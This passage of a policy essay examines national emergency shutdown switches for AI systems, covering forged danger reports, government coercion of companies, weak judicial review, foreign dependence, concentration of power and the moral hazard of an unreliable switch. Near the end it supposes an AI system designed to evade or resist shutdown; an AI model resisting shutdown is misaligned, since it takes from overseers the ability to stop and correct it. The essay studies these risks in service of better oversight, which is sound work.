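Attackers might not need the keys if they can deceive the officials who hold them. If the threshold for a shutdown is 1.25%, a forged report that raises the officials' estimate of the danger from 0.5% to 2% is enough to trigger one. A hostile state could use this to close down a rival's hospitals or banks for a day. Confirming reports through a second source would help, but a real emergency might not leave time for it.

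Some people will misuse a shutdown switch just to make mischief. In 2018, one British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

### Pressure on companies and countries

A government could use a shutdown power to pressure a company without ordering a shutdown. A company earning $50 billion a year would lose about $137 million in revenue for each day offline, or $2.6 billion over 19 days. To avoid that loss, it might give in to an unrelated demand, such as handing over customers' data.

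To limit such abuse, Perez proposes that each order name the activity to be stopped, give reasons, and expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. A three-day limit would reduce the threatened loss to about $410 million. But in a real emergency, officials would have to spend part of those three days preparing the case for renewal.

Judicial review is another safeguard, but a dispute over offshore drilling shows how weak it can be. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A federal judge blocked the order, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". The department withdrew it and issued a new order with the same effect. An appeals court held that this was not contempt, because the judge had blocked only the first order. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling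 companies later went bankrupt. Requiring a judge's approval in advance would protect companies better, but it would delay a shutdown by hours or days.

Countries that rely on foreign AI also worry that another government could have it shut off. CyberScoop questions whether foreign governments would want to run American agents if American companies had to keep a remote kill switch ready. In Britain, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones has proposed emergency powers to shut down AI systems and data centers. Such powers could not keep an American model available in Britain if Washington ordered its withdrawal. IT Pro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports the argument that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

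A country could protect itself by running its own copy of a model under its own control, or by sharing the keys with its allies. Both options make an emergency shutdown less reliable, because other governments could not stop the national copy, and an ally with a veto might refuse or respond too late. Buying from several suppliers avoids this problem, though it costs more and the other models may not be as good.

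### Who holds the power

A national switch would give a great deal of power to whoever controlled it. The UK amendment would let regulations give one minister "last-resort powers" over data centers, according to ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*. The minister could use them against a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security, Computer Weekly reports. A minister who could both declare the emergency and choose the target might close a service that critics of the government relied on, or spare an ally's.

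Dividing the power to order a shutdown would make abuse harder. For example, one office could declare the emergency, another could order the shutdown, and a judge could review the order within a day. Each handover adds delay, and the two offices might disagree. Holding the review after the shutdown saves time, but the people affected lose service until the judge rules.

Leaving the shutdown power with private companies doesn't remove the risk of misuse, since a developer can already cut off its own customers. Spreading the power among many volunteers makes it less reliable. Starting in 2008, security companies and the organizations that manage internet addresses voluntarily worked together to contain a malicious program called Conficker. One participant told a later review that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

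### Could a switch make people less safe?

In *Why calling for a ‘kill switch’ is the wrong way to think*, Wintermeier calls the kill switch a seductive idea that obscures how AI models work and how they get out of control. People who believe a reliable switch exists may be less careful about what they build. Axios notes that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

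An unreliable switch could make catastrophe more likely if companies take more risks because they trust it. Suppose that without a switch there is a 1% chance each year of an emergency that ends in catastrophe. A switch that works 80% of the time reduces that chance to 0.2%. Even if confidence in the switch leads companies to take three times as much risk, the chance rises only to 0.6%, which is still lower than with no switch. But if the switch works only 20% of the time, tripling the risk raises the chance to 2.4%. With that switch, a 25% increase in risk-taking is enough to cancel the benefit.

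An imperfect switch is therefore worth having if people know how imperfect it is and behave accordingly. That is a reason to test it often and publish the results, including the failures. But tests interrupt work, and publishing too much detail could help an attacker. Even a switch that passes 12 monthly tests in a row could have a true failure rate as high as 22% (at the usual 95% confidence level). And a successful test on a cooperative system is little evidence of how the switch would work on one that resists.

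The history of escalators suggests that it is a mistake to hide a switch because people might misuse it. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicizing its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. Boston's transit authority ran a campaign about its buttons after the fatal accident of February 2026 described earlier. That July the same escalator trapped another rider, and this time someone stopped it within about two minutes.
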